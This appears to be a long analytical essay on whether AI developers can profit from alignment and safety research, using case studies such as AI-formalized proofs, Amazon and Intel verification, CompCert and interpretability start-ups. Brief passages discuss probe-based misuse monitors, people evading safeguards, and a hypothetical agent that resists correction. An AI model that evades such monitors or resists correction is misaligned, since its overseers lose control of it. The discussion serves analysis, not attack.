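AI systems now do much of the work that once limited a mathematical result to a few specialists. How much this shortens a developer's lead depends on whether a rival has to formalize a known proof for a proof checker, prove an existing conjecture, or find the right definitions.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked version. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalize the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* quotes him as saying that the new version follows the published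 literature and "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was much more impressed by what it showed about the speed of formalization. At the public price of a similar model, the agents' output would have cost about $300,000.

The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a proof of about 15,000 pages by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff and dozens of agents formalized it in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, contains the plan they gave the agents, which follows the original proof. The team had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record, and the work also produced a new result in group theory. A developer that publishes a safety theorem with an ordinary written proof should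 therefore expect rivals to be able to check it by machine within weeks at most.

Proving a conjecture is harder because there is no published proof to follow, but AI has shortened that work too. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that its Astra model had solved ten open problems, according to The Next Web. Rivals with the same tools can also finish at nearly the same time. Scientific American describes two teams that used the same OpenAI model on one cryptography problem. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai ran it inside a system built at the University of California, Los Angeles, that helps models propose and criticize solutions. Seyoon Ragavan directed it in two-hour stretches, correcting its course between them, and submitted his paper three hours and 18 minutes after theirs. The case shows how short a lead can be when everyone can buy the same prover, but it is weak evidence of how often near-ties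 happen, because they attract attention.

Hearing about a result may also be enough to prompt a rival to work on the same problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, soon after the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge obtained their own result. Scientific American (2026) reports that OpenAI developed its proof over a weekend, and that Buckmaster believed the company had heard about the pair's result before then. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that their work had influenced the proof and said the company had used neither their prompt nor their proofs.

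If a developer proves a conjecture with a private model, its lead probably lasts until rivals have a similarly strong model and think to ask the same question. Rivals may get such a model in only about four months, judging by how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. They can take much longer to think of the question if the developer keeps the conjecture secret, but not if the conjecture is well known, because others in the field are already asking it.

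Finding the right definitions is the hard part of agent foundations. Before 2016, nobody could have asked an AI system to prove the main theorem of logical induction, because nobody had defined a good reasoner as one whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. The Fermat project started from a far better position, because mathematicians had already settled the concepts its agents had to express, and software could compare the final statement with the one in the standard library of Lean, a proof checker. Anthropic reports that people wrote only the one-line statement of the final theorem, while the agents wrote the other statements and checked one another's. A year earlier, a member of another AI formalization project wrote on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, that his team still checked critical statements by hand. In agent foundations, no library contains the correct definition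 of a goal or of an agent that accepts correction, and Lean can verify theorems about a useless definition as well as theorems about a good one.

None of these projects tested whether AI can find such definitions, and it may well learn to. For now, a developer that finds one could lead for years by keeping it secret. The lead would end abruptly once the definition became known, because definitions are usually short and rivals could use AI to work out the consequences. In the past, the finder would have had years to explore the resulting theorems before others caught up, but that advantage is disappearing.

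### What a lead is worth

Suppose a safety result lets a developer earn an extra $2 million a month while its rivals don't have it. If the lead lasts four months, like the average open-weight gap, it is worth 4 × $2 million = $8 million. If the developer first uses the result eight years after the discovery and discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the lead is worth $8 million ÷ 1.1⁸, or about $3.7 million, on the day of the discovery. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the extra profit from a safety theorem.

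The $3.7 million figure also depends on the developer still having the result to itself after eight years. If rivals have a one-in-five chance each year of learning or rediscovering it, the chance that it stays private for eight years is 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent, and the expected value of the lead falls to about $630,000. Leaks and rediscovery reduce the value much more than the discount rate does here, because they can eliminate the lead before it has earned anything.

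AI speeds up both the developer and its rivals, which raises the result's value by shortening the wait and lowers it by shortening the lead. If AI halves both, the developer gets $4 million after four years instead of $8 million after eight. That is worth about $2.7 million today if the result is certain to stay private. If the yearly risk of losing that privacy is the same as before, the expected value is about $1.1 million, which is more than before because the result has to stay private for only four years. A shorter wait can therefore make up for a shorter lead, but only if the developer can keep the result private while it builds. If the result is already public, rivals are building too, and the lead depends on who builds faster.

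### Whether a lead compounds

The calculation treats the extra profit as ending on the day rivals catch up. One objection is that a company learns by using a method, so its version is still better than a newcomer's when the newcomer starts. For example, the first developer to deploy a new monitor sees real attempts to evade it and can train the next version on them. If that developer's extra profit shrank by a fifth each month after rivals arrived, instead of vanishing, the later months would add another $8 million. The lead would then be worth $16 million at first use, or about $7.5 million after discounting over eight years.

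Levin and colleagues' Yale survey gives this idea some support, since managers' scores for lead time, secrecy and the learning curve tended to rise and fall together for processes. In AI, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with proprietary models may pull ahead by training them directly on user feedback.

If such learning compounded strongly, open-weight models should be falling further behind, but Raschka's figures show no steady trend in that direction. The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Developers of proprietary models can still profit from a constant lead. Interconnects says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best proprietary models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But a company needs a series of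 improvements to stay ahead this way, so a single theorem would not be enough.

Followers can learn from the leader's work as well. Two months after the Fermat proof, Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, described a second run in which 1,000 agents produced another proof of the theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes) as the first run, and their proof was a seventh as long. They had a newer model, as well as 59 intermediate milestones, the definitions, a sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first run. Both runs took place at Anthropic, so no rival was catching up, but Anthropic has published the whole first proof, and any company could now start from it. Once the experience a developer has written down gets out, it helps followers as much as the developer, so only what stays in its staff's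 heads or its private data can extend a lead.

### Where a lead could pay

Lead time gives developers little advantage in agent foundations today. The main results have no commercial use yet, and researchers publish most of them, so rivals can copy them long before they bring in any money. A developer that privately found a definition it could use immediately would have a valuable lead, possibly lasting years, but logical induction has been public for a decade without producing such a definition.

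In formal verification, a developer that is first to prove a clearly stated property may keep its lead for only days or weeks, because rivals can buy much the same AI help. Better software for proving things about large models might give it a lead of several months. Skill in writing specifications might do the same, but rivals also learn what to prove from each specification the developer shows to customers or regulators.

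Interpretability theory is the kind of alignment theory most likely to give a developer a worthwhile lead. The developer can apply a result to the model it is already training, while rivals need time to rebuild the method for theirs. The two recent safety methods and the open-weight gap suggest a lead of roughly two to six months, long enough to cover one model release. A developer that published the theorem promptly could still get part of that lead if it finished the software before the paper came out.

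## Compute, model access and distribution as complementary assets

A developer's lead ends when its rivals get the same method working. The developer can still earn more than they do if profiting from the method also requires something they lack, such as enough computing power, access to a particular model or a large number of customers. The economist David Teece explained in 1986 why the owners of such complementary assets often make more money from an invention than the inventor does.

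### Teece's explanation

*Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, Teece's revised version of his 1986 paper, uses the CAT scanner as its main example. The British company EMI developed the scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. By the time EMI engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention in 1979, the company had already lost the market. Hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and EMI could not provide enough of either. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had a reputation for good service. They could take a scanner apart, copy its essential features and sell their own version to hospitals that already knew them.

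Teece argued that the division of profits from an innovation depends on how easily rivals can copy it and on who owns the assets needed to use it. He gave the formula for Coca-Cola syrup as an example of something easy to protect, and the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best way to divide limited resources among competing uses, as an example of something almost impossible to protect. A published safety theorem is much more like the simplex algorithm.

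An asset is *generic* if it serves many purposes, such as a factory that can make almost any running shoe. An innovator can rent one cheaply because many companies offer them. An asset is *specialized* if it has to fit the innovation. When Mazda sold cars with rotary engines, for example, it needed repair shops equipped for those engines. Few companies will build such assets for someone else's invention, because they lose the investment if the deal falls through. Companies that already own them can bargain for a large part of the profit. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel summarize who gets most of the value:

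| | Generic assets | Specialized assets |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to copy | Customers | The owners of the assets |
| Hard to copy | The innovator | The innovator and the owners of the assets, who share it |

Competitors can freely copy a published theorem. If any company can use it with rented computers, competition passes nearly all the benefit on to customers. If it is useful only to companies that own something scarce, those companies keep most of the benefit, even if someone else proved the theorem.

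A developer with compute, model access and distribution can profit from an alignment theorem it publishes, but it can profit just as much from one that a university publishes. These assets are therefore a weaker reason to pay for theory than they first appear, because it may be cheaper to wait for others to produce it.

### What AI developers own

Azoulay and colleagues applied Teece's argument to AI and predicted that a few firms would dominate the market for the most capable models and control six assets. The last column of the table below adds how each asset could help a developer use a safety result.

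| Asset | What it includes | Use with a safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Computing environment | Chips, networks and software for training | Testing a method on a full-sized model |
| Model serving | Running a model for customers | Applying a monitor to every request |
| Safety and governance | Audits, safeguards, oversight boards | Putting a new check into practice quickly |
| Benchmarks | Tests of ability and safety | Measuring whether the method helped |
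| Training data | Large collections, some of them private | Training a model with the method |
| Data network effects | Improvements that come from users' feedback | Learning how people get around a safeguard |

Computing power is generic in principle, because anyone can rent it, but few companies can afford the amounts needed. Azoulay and colleagues cite Meta's plan to own 350,000 advanced Nvidia chips by the end of 2024, worth about $10 billion at retail prices. A shortage of capacity can help competitors. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel describe how Immunex launched a successful arthritis drug in 1998 without enough factory capacity to meet demand, which gave Johnson & Johnson an opening to sell a rival drug.

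A developer with more users can spread the cost of a result over more people. Suppose a better monitor costs $5 million to develop and saves 10 cents per user each year by preventing failures. A company with 1 million users would save $100,000 a year and take 50 years to recover the cost, while a company with 500 million users would save $50 million a year. Google, Microsoft and Meta can reach that many people through browsers and messaging apps they already own.

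Azoulay and colleagues include safety on their list because a developer with working safeguards can test new models more efficiently and is more credible when it says they are safe. That credibility is valuable mainly if customers or regulators ask for it.

In 2023, Meta lost control of its Llama model but kept its other assets. It had given selected researchers access to the model, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. Azoulay and colleagues calculate that by the end of the year, 30 percent of the new language models from start-ups and academic groups were based on Llama or its direct descendants. Despite the leak, customers still adopted the proprietary models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

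In 2025 the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a service through which software developers buy access to many companies' models. They found that closed models handled about 80 percent of tokens at about six times the average price of open models, which implies that open models had about 20 percent of use but only about 4 percent of revenue. Customers often chose closed models even when an open one was cheaper and scored better. This suggests that they were paying for something besides the model's ability, such as reliability or familiarity. OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, though, and its data exclude chatbot subscriptions.

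Azoulay and colleagues warn that these assets can lose their value, for example when methods for cheaply adapting an existing model reduce the need for large amounts of computing power. They also think new companies might end up owning the most important assets, since it is not yet clear what those will be.

### Verified software at Amazon

Companies have used formal verification for decades, so there is better evidence about its returns than about those of any other field related to alignment theory. One of the largest users is Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage.

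AWS customers write policies that specify who may do what with their data. A program called the authorization engine checks requests against those policies more than a billion times a second. It allows a request if some policy allows it and no policy denies it. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how AWS spent four years replacing the engine with one that it had proved correct. The team wrote a specification of how the old engine behaved and proved 52 statements about it, including that one denial outweighs any number of permissions. They then wrote a fast new engine in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it met the specification.

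The specification could still have been wrong, so AWS ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests and compared their answers. Early versions gave different answers in rare cases because the specification had missed details of the old engine's behavior. The eighth version gave the same answers as the old engine on a quadrillion (10¹⁵) requests, and AWS put it into service in 2024.

Chakarov and colleagues report that the new engine is three times faster. AWS's *An unexpected discovery* says 50 percent faster, and a summary of an engineers' talk from AWS (2024) gives an improvement of 65 percent. The figures may be closer than they look, because if 65 percent is the reduction in time per decision, the engine is about 2.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.35). At a billion requests a second, cutting one microsecond from each would save the work of about 1,000 processor cores running nonstop.

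Engineers at AWS say that proofs help them make software faster, because they can try risky shortcuts and check that nothing has broken. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that engineers sped up RSA encryption on one of Amazon's processors by up to 94 percent and proved the faster code correct. The team behind part of the S3 storage service used to release improvements three or four times a year, and now does so every one to two months. These figures all come from Amazon, and some of the gain probably came from the rewriting rather than the proofs, since rewriting old software often makes it faster anyway.

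Amazon has made many of its tools open source, including Dafny, P (a language for modeling systems made of many computers), and the code and proofs for Cedar, a newer language for writing access policies. Competitors can download these tools, but they don't get Amazon's quadrillion authorization requests or the service that handles them. Ceccagnoli and Rothaermel note that companies with strong complementary assets sometimes choose to weaken the protection on their own ideas. Tesla, for example, opened its patents in 2014, possibly to encourage other companies to adopt its technology as a standard. Amazon's reason may be similar. Brooker and Desai complain that few graduates learn formal methods, and free tools make it easier for new engineers to learn the ones Amazon uses.

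Amazon has also benefited from theory that others paid for. Its Nitro Isolation Engine keeps customers who share a physical machine from reading or changing each other's data. The proof that it works is 330,000 lines long, according to Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation*. Mulligan (2025) told other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine* that the engine built on decades of research in the field and was inspired by several earlier projects, including the verified operating system kernel seL4. Amazon also released AutoCorrode, the library behind the proofs.

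The Nitro Isolation Engine runs on machines with Graviton5, a processor that Amazon designed and uses in its own data centers. Amazon did not release this hardware. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof assumes that the processor and the Rust compiler work correctly, and so far it covers only the operations that start, run and shut down a customer's virtual machine. AWS plans to let outsiders inspect the source code and proofs. It would give up little by doing so, because the code and proofs are much less useful without the machines.

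### Chip makers after the Pentium fault

In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The chip estimated each digit of an answer from a lookup table that was missing some entries. Intel blamed an error in a script for five missing entries, but *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), an analysis of the chip's circuits, finds 16 missing entries, only five of which cause wrong answers, and traces them to a mathematical mistake in the table's definition. Intel first called the problem minor, then agreed to replace everyone's faulty chips at a cost of $475 million.

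Intel has used formal verification on arithmetic circuits ever since. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) explains the main method. Symbolic simulation runs a circuit on variables such as *a* and *b* instead of particular numbers such as 0 and 1, and produces a formula for the output. Engineers compare that formula with the correct one, so a single run covers every possible input. Testing every input individually would be impossible, because two 80-bit numbers can be combined in 2¹⁶⁰ ways. Intel has verified the calculating circuits of all its Core processors this way since 2005.

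For the Core i7, Intel went further and used verification in place of most of the usual testing of the part that carries out calculations. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues report in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* that this took about 20 person-years, with a team about the same size as a normal testing team or slightly larger. Three bugs still got through to the first physical chips, the fewest for any major part of the processor. One escaped because the specification was incomplete, another because the team had not yet verified that circuit, and the third because two parts of the chip followed an agreed procedure that was wrong.

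If a person-year costs $250,000, the project cost about $5 million, roughly 1 percent of what the Pentium fault cost. The work would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such loss by just over one percentage point. Intel would get that benefit even if every other chip maker verified its processors too.

Other chip makers also used formal verification. In 1995 the developers of ACL2, a free theorem prover, worked with AMD to prove that AMD's K5 processor would divide correctly. Anna Slobodová, one of the Intel engineers who described the Core i7 project, later worked on verification at Centaur, a small maker of compatible processors. *Microcode Verification* describes Centaur's mathematical model, written in ACL2, of the small built-in programs that carry out a processor's complex instructions. So Intel's knowledge of verification did not stay exclusive. But each company needed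 its own unreleased designs to use the methods, and kept the savings from the faults it avoided.

### A compiler sold under license

CompCert is the clearest case of a company selling the product of a proof. A compiler translates a program that people can read into instructions for a processor, and a bug in it can turn a correct program into a faulty one. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, a French public research institute, built CompCert to compile the C language and wrote a computer-checked proof that the translated program behaves as the original specifies. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah tested eleven C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found hundreds of bugs, but the few in CompCert were all in parts that Leroy's team had not verified.

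Anyone can read CompCert's code and proofs and use them for research without charge. Businesses need a license, which the German company AbsInt sells. Copyright makes this possible. It does not cover the theorem, but a competitor that wanted to avoid paying would have to write its own compiler and prove it correct. AbsInt already sold analysis tools to makers of aircraft and industrial equipment, so it had the customers and could help them with the paperwork that safety certification requires. The engine maker MTU used CompCert to compile control software for emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

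CompCert's market is narrow because free compilers such as GCC are good enough for most programmers and often produce faster code. Public money also funded much of the original research, so the license fees did not have to cover the theory. CompCert shows that a company can earn money from verified software, but it is weak evidence that a company would have paid for the years of research behind it.

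The Amazon, Intel and CompCert projects all depended on a precise specification. Amazon could copy the behavior of its old engine, Intel knew what division should produce, and Leroy could state what a C program does. An AI developer could write such a specification for the software around its model, such as the system that decides which files an AI agent may open, but it has no comparable specification for alignment of the model itself.

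### Model access and interpretability

The most important complementary asset for interpretability theory is the model itself, since usually only the developer can record a closed model's internal activity. Outside researchers have to work on open-weight models, which are rarely the most capable.

Applying interpretability theory can also take a lot of computing power. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its small open-weight Gemma 2 models. Building it took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-3, and about 20 million gigabytes of storage for the models' recorded activity. Google could give Gemma Scope away without helping rivals monitor their own products, because the features it identifies are specific to Gemma.

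Developers already use their access to internal activity in commercial monitors. The simplest kind is a *linear probe*. If a model's internal activity at some layer is the list of numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, …, *aₙ*, the probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *wₙaₙ*

The developer chooses the probe's weights by training it on examples of harmful and harmless requests, and flags any request that the probe scores high enough. The model computes its internal activity anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A company without access to that activity would have to run a second model to read the text. In January 2026 Anthropic described a system that combines probes with a series of classifiers. It used about a fortieth of the computing power of a single classifier that read every exchange in full.

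Theory accounts for only part of this saving. The idea that features are directions explains why probes can work, but engineers can train them without knowing any theorems about superposition. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoders detected harmful requests less well than ordinary linear probes, and it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. This suggests that even a developer with every asset it needs will earn nothing from a theory until it leads to a better tool than the simple one the developer already has.

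### Agent foundations and the owners of marketplaces

Teece thought complementary assets matter little while companies are still competing over an industry's basic design, and become decisive once one design becomes standard and companies can build around it. Agent foundations is still at the early stage. Logical induction is too slow to build into a product, and researchers have not agreed on what a theory of goals should look like, so a developer's chips and customers add little to the value of its results.

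Auction theory, another mathematical study of idealized decision-makers, suggests who might profit from alignment theory. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey proved that when bids are sealed and the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid, nobody can do better than to bid what the item is worth to them. Someone who values a painting at $10,000 but bids $9,000 would pay the same price if they won, but might lose to a bid of $9,500. Four decades later, Google began selling advertisements through auctions in which each winner paid just enough to stay ahead of the next bidder. Facebook adopted a design closer to Vickrey's. Both companies made far more from such auctions than Vickrey did, because they owned the advertising space.

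A company that runs a marketplace where AI agents trade with each other could be in a similar position. It could require agents to provide machine-checked evidence that they will cooperate, much as FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent will, and charge for each transaction regardless of who had proved the theorems. Such a marketplace might also be a long way off, and a company that expects to own one has little reason to pay for the theory so far in advance.

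### Shannon at Bell Laboratories

At least one company has paid for theory of this kind. Claude Shannon was working at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, when he published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" in 1948. He proved that every communication channel has a maximum rate, its capacity, below which it can carry information with as few errors as one likes. Above that rate, errors are unavoidable. For a channel of bandwidth *W*, with a signal of power *S* and noise of power *N*, the capacity is

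*C* = *W* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise can carry at most 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 30,000 bits a second. Shannon proved that codes could come close to this limit but did not explain how to build a practical one. A French team first came very close to the limit in 1993, with a method called turbo coding.

AT&T let Shannon publish information theory, so any company could use it. AT&T lost little by this, since it had almost no rivals. It owned the companies that served about four-fifths of American telephones, as well as most of the long-distance network and the factory that made its equipment. Most of the savings from using telephone lines better would therefore go to AT&T, even if other companies learned the theory too. If a theory cost $10 million and saved the whole industry $30 million, a company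 with four-fifths of the market would save $24 million and come out ahead by funding it, while a company with a fifth would save only $6 million and lose money.

AT&T also had a guaranteed income that AI developers lack. Its local telephone companies paid it a percentage of their revenue, which helped to fund Bell Laboratories, and regulators let those companies recover such costs from customers. After the government broke up AT&T in 1984, the laboratories gradually moved toward work with quicker commercial results. The change fits Teece's theory, though it could also reflect the loss of that income. Shannon also needed little beyond a salary and time to think, so a much smaller company could have afforded him.

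### When several developers own the same assets

No AI developer has a position like AT&T's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each have their own closed models, large amounts of computing power, safety staff and many customers. These assets keep out a start-up that has only a good theorem, but do little to protect the three companies from each other. For example, Google DeepMind published its own work on probes in the same month that Anthropic described its probes. That work had helped Google DeepMind deploy misuse monitors in Gemini, and neither company needed anything the other owned.

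A standard model of competition, which the French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published in 1838, shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* companies sell the same service. Each decides how much to supply, and the price is 100 minus the total supply. Each unit costs 40 to produce, and a new theorem would cut that to 30. In this model, if all *n* companies have the same unit cost *c*, each earns a profit of ((100 − *c*)/(*n* + 1))². With three companies, each earns (60/4)² = 225 before the theorem and (70/4)² = 306 if all of them use it, a gain of 81. If only one company can use the theorem, its profit rises to 506, a gain of 281. The same calculation for other numbers of companies gives these results:

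| Number of companies | Gain to the discoverer if all use the theorem | Gain if only the discoverer uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 325 | 325 |
| 3 | 81 | 281 |
| 10 | 11 | 182 |

A monopolist like AT&T gains just as much from the theorem when outsiders know it too. A company with two rivals loses about 70 percent of its gain when they can also use the theorem, and a company with nine rivals loses 94 percent. So the objection is right that complementary assets do not protect one large developer from another. But assets that keep the number of competitors small let each competitor get some of the benefit of a theorem that everyone knows.

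How much of a shared saving developers keep depends on how they compete. Cournot's model, in which companies choose how much to supply, suits AI while chips are scarce, because developers must decide how much computing power to buy long before they sell access to it. If chips became plentiful and customers saw AI models as interchangeable, developers would cut prices until customers received the whole saving. The high prices of closed models in 2025 suggest that customers did not see them as interchangeable with open ones, but are weaker evidence of how closely closed models compete with one another.

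Besides cutting costs, a safety result may prevent a disaster that would have damaged one developer, as Intel's verification was meant to do. That developer keeps the benefit no matter how many rivals it has.

### Which fields gain the most

Formal verification has the strongest record of returns. Amazon and Intel used it to improve systems they owned, and profited even though rivals could get similar tools. Their experience supports paying engineers to verify the software around an AI developer's models. It is a weaker reason to pay for new theory, because much of the theory behind the Amazon and Intel projects was already public.

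In interpretability, a developer's own model is a specialized complementary asset that no outsider can copy. It protects the application of a result better than patents or secrecy protect the result itself. But every large developer with its own model is equally protected in this way, so the return is likely to be a saving for each of them, such as cheaper monitors or fewer failures, rather than an advantage over the others. Simple methods have provided most of that saving so far.

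Agent foundations has no commercial product for these assets to support. If its results become useful, the profit will probably go to the companies that own the marketplaces and platforms where agents interact, and those companies may have had no part in the research.

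## Payment for safety by customers, insurers and regulators

A developer that cannot keep a safety result from its rivals may still earn money from being safe. Customers might pay more for a model they trust, insurers might charge the developer less, and a regulator might allow the sale of a model that it would otherwise block. On this view, the returns go to the developer with the safer product and the better record, even if rivals know the same theorem.

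Some evidence suggests that a focus on safety attracts customers. Fortune (2026) reports that it has helped Anthropic win business from big companies. But this is Anthropic's own explanation, and many of those companies also want a model that writes good code, so it is hard to know how much of their business is due to safety.

### Safety that customers notice

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a man whose grandmother had died that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline's rules did not allow this, and it refused to pay. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered it to give him about 800 Canadian dollars. A company that offers a public chatbot bears the cost of such mistakes, so it has a reason to prefer a model that makes fewer of them and that strangers can't trick into revealing private data.

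Much alignment theory concerns systems that nobody has built yet, such as an agent that resists correction and is far more capable than its makers. An airline choosing a chatbot this year gains nothing from a theorem about that agent. The theorem may become valuable once such agents are on sale, but by then every developer may know it.

Some safety research also improves products. Learning from human feedback began as safety research and turned out to make chatbots more pleasant to use. Customers paid for it, but only once it had become a training method that improved the product.

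### A model of who pays

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out how much safety a market pays for when one company provides a model and several competing firms build products on it. In its example, the firms are travel agencies that each run a chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the agencies money but don't directly cost the provider anything.

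The provider first decides how much safety data to collect and train on. Each firm then negotiates a fee with the provider, decides how much safety data of its own to add, and chooses how much to sell, as in Cournot's model. A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

*a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

where *n* is the provider's data and *k* is the firm's own. The number *a* is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how much accidents add, and β sets how quickly they fall as data accumulates. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects the fact that the provider's general data suits a travel agency less well than the agency's own. If ρ is 0.5, then 2,500 batches from the provider do as much good as 50 of the firm's own.

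Tsoy solves the model backwards. Each firm has a target amount of data, the point at which another batch costs as much as it saves. If the target is 80 and the provider's data is worth 50, the firm adds 30. Competition generally raises these targets above the level that would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer firm gains partly by taking customers from its rivals.

The provider profits from safety only through its fees. Suppose there are ten firms, and a batch of data costs a firm $100,000 but costs the provider $10,000. Each firm pays a flat subscription, and bargaining gives the provider half of whatever the firm gains from the model. The provider's 625th batch saves each firm about $2,000 in data it no longer has to collect, or $20,000 across all ten. The provider receives half of that, which just covers the cost of the batch, so it stops there.

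The industry as a whole would do best if the provider collected 2,500 batches, the last of which would save the ten firms $10,000 in total. Stopping at 625 saves the provider $18.75 million, but each firm then has to collect 25 more batches itself, at a total cost of $25 million. The products are equally safe either way, so stopping early costs the industry a net $6.25 million. The firms would pay the provider to do more, but each one negotiates alone, and the fees don't fully compensate the provider.

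Tsoy then asks what various rules would do:

| Intervention | Provider's data | Firms' own data | Total safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard for finished products | Same or more | Enough to reach the standard | Rises if the standard is above what the market reaches by itself |
| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Enough to reach the standard | Less | Rises only once the provider's data exceeds the firms' target |
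| Higher fines for accidents | Same or more | Higher target | Rises |
| Subsidy for the firms' data | Same or less | Higher target | Rises if the firms collect data of their own |
| Subsidy for the provider's data | More | Less | Rises only if the firms collect none |

In the example, a rule requiring the provider to collect 2,500 batches would recover the wasted $6.25 million without making any product safer. If the target were 80, the provider would have to collect more than 6,400 batches (80²) to improve safety, at a cost of over $64 million. Strict standards and fines also reduce profits, so firms might not adopt the model, or the provider might leave the market.

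The provider might also be liable for accidents. If the law only moves some of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's safety spending or profit changes. New liability gives more reason to invest in safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, so it increases safety only if training can prevent most of the accidents it covers.

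Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators can audit safety and enforce every rule perfectly. It also treats safety as something a company buys in batches. A useful theorem would more likely increase the safety gained from each batch, for instance by making the provider's data carry over better to each firm. Customers would still pay for that through fees, but competing providers could use the theorem too.

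### Interpretability as a product

Interpretability is the part of alignment theory with the most obvious customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in a 2025 talk published by the Council on Foreign Relations that the company invested in interpretability very early, when the field had little or no commercial value. By April 2025, when he published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he expected to make money from it. He wrote that companies avoid using AI models in high-stakes finance because they cannot set firm limits on the models' mistakes, and that the law requires mortgage lenders to explain their decisions. Anthropic would therefore try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially where customers value explanations.

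In the same passage, Amodei told competitors who disliked this prospect to invest more in interpretability. He also favored laws requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test their models, partly so that they could learn from each other. A company that wanted to keep a unique advantage would be unlikely to ask for either. The passage is better evidence that Amodei wanted more interpretability research than that he expected Anthropic to keep the profits.

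Mortgage lending is a good example of how theory could earn money. A lender needs the real reason for a refusal, not just a plausible one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, conclude that current interpretability techniques rest on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead people who use them incorrectly. A theorem that established when an explanation is correct would fix the defect that keeps interpretability tools out of this market. However, lenders can instead use a simple scoring formula, which is easy to explain without any theory of neural networks.

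Goodfire, a San Francisco start-up, already sells interpretability software that finds and adjusts features inside a model, along with its researchers' help in using it. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded the company in 2024. McGrath had helped start Google DeepMind's interpretability team. Anthropic joined a $50 million investment in Goodfire in April 2025, and investors added $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

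Goodfire's customers and partners mostly want something other than protection from dangerous AI. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, built Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Goodfire found features in the model that match known biological structures, such as the boundaries between coding and noncoding parts of a gene. Goodfire has also worked with the Mayo Clinic on genomics. For Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, it built probes that detect personal information in messages to AI agents.

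These services rest partly on theory, because the superposition hypothesis guides the search for features. Rakuten could not train on its customers' real messages, so Goodfire trained the probes on synthetic ones. It reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features generalized better to real messages than probes on the model's raw activations. Google DeepMind had found the opposite for harmful requests, so the theory's contribution seems to depend on the task. Any competitor can read the theory, and customers are paying for Goodfire's software, its know-how and the work of applying them to their own models. Goodfire's valuation reflects what investors hope it will earn.

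### Why buyers may not pay for hidden quality

A customer will pay extra for safety only if it can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970) explains the problem using the example of used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad, but buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer only what an average car is worth, owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls.

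Suppose customers would pay $100 a year for a carefully tested model and $60 for a carelessly tested one. Careful testing raises a developer's cost per customer from $55 to $85. That $30 is less than the $40 the testing is worth to the customer, so everyone would be better off with it. If half the developers are careful but customers can't tell which, customers will pay about $80. A careful developer then loses $5 on each customer, so it stops testing carefully or leaves the market. Once every model is carelessly tested, the price falls to $60.

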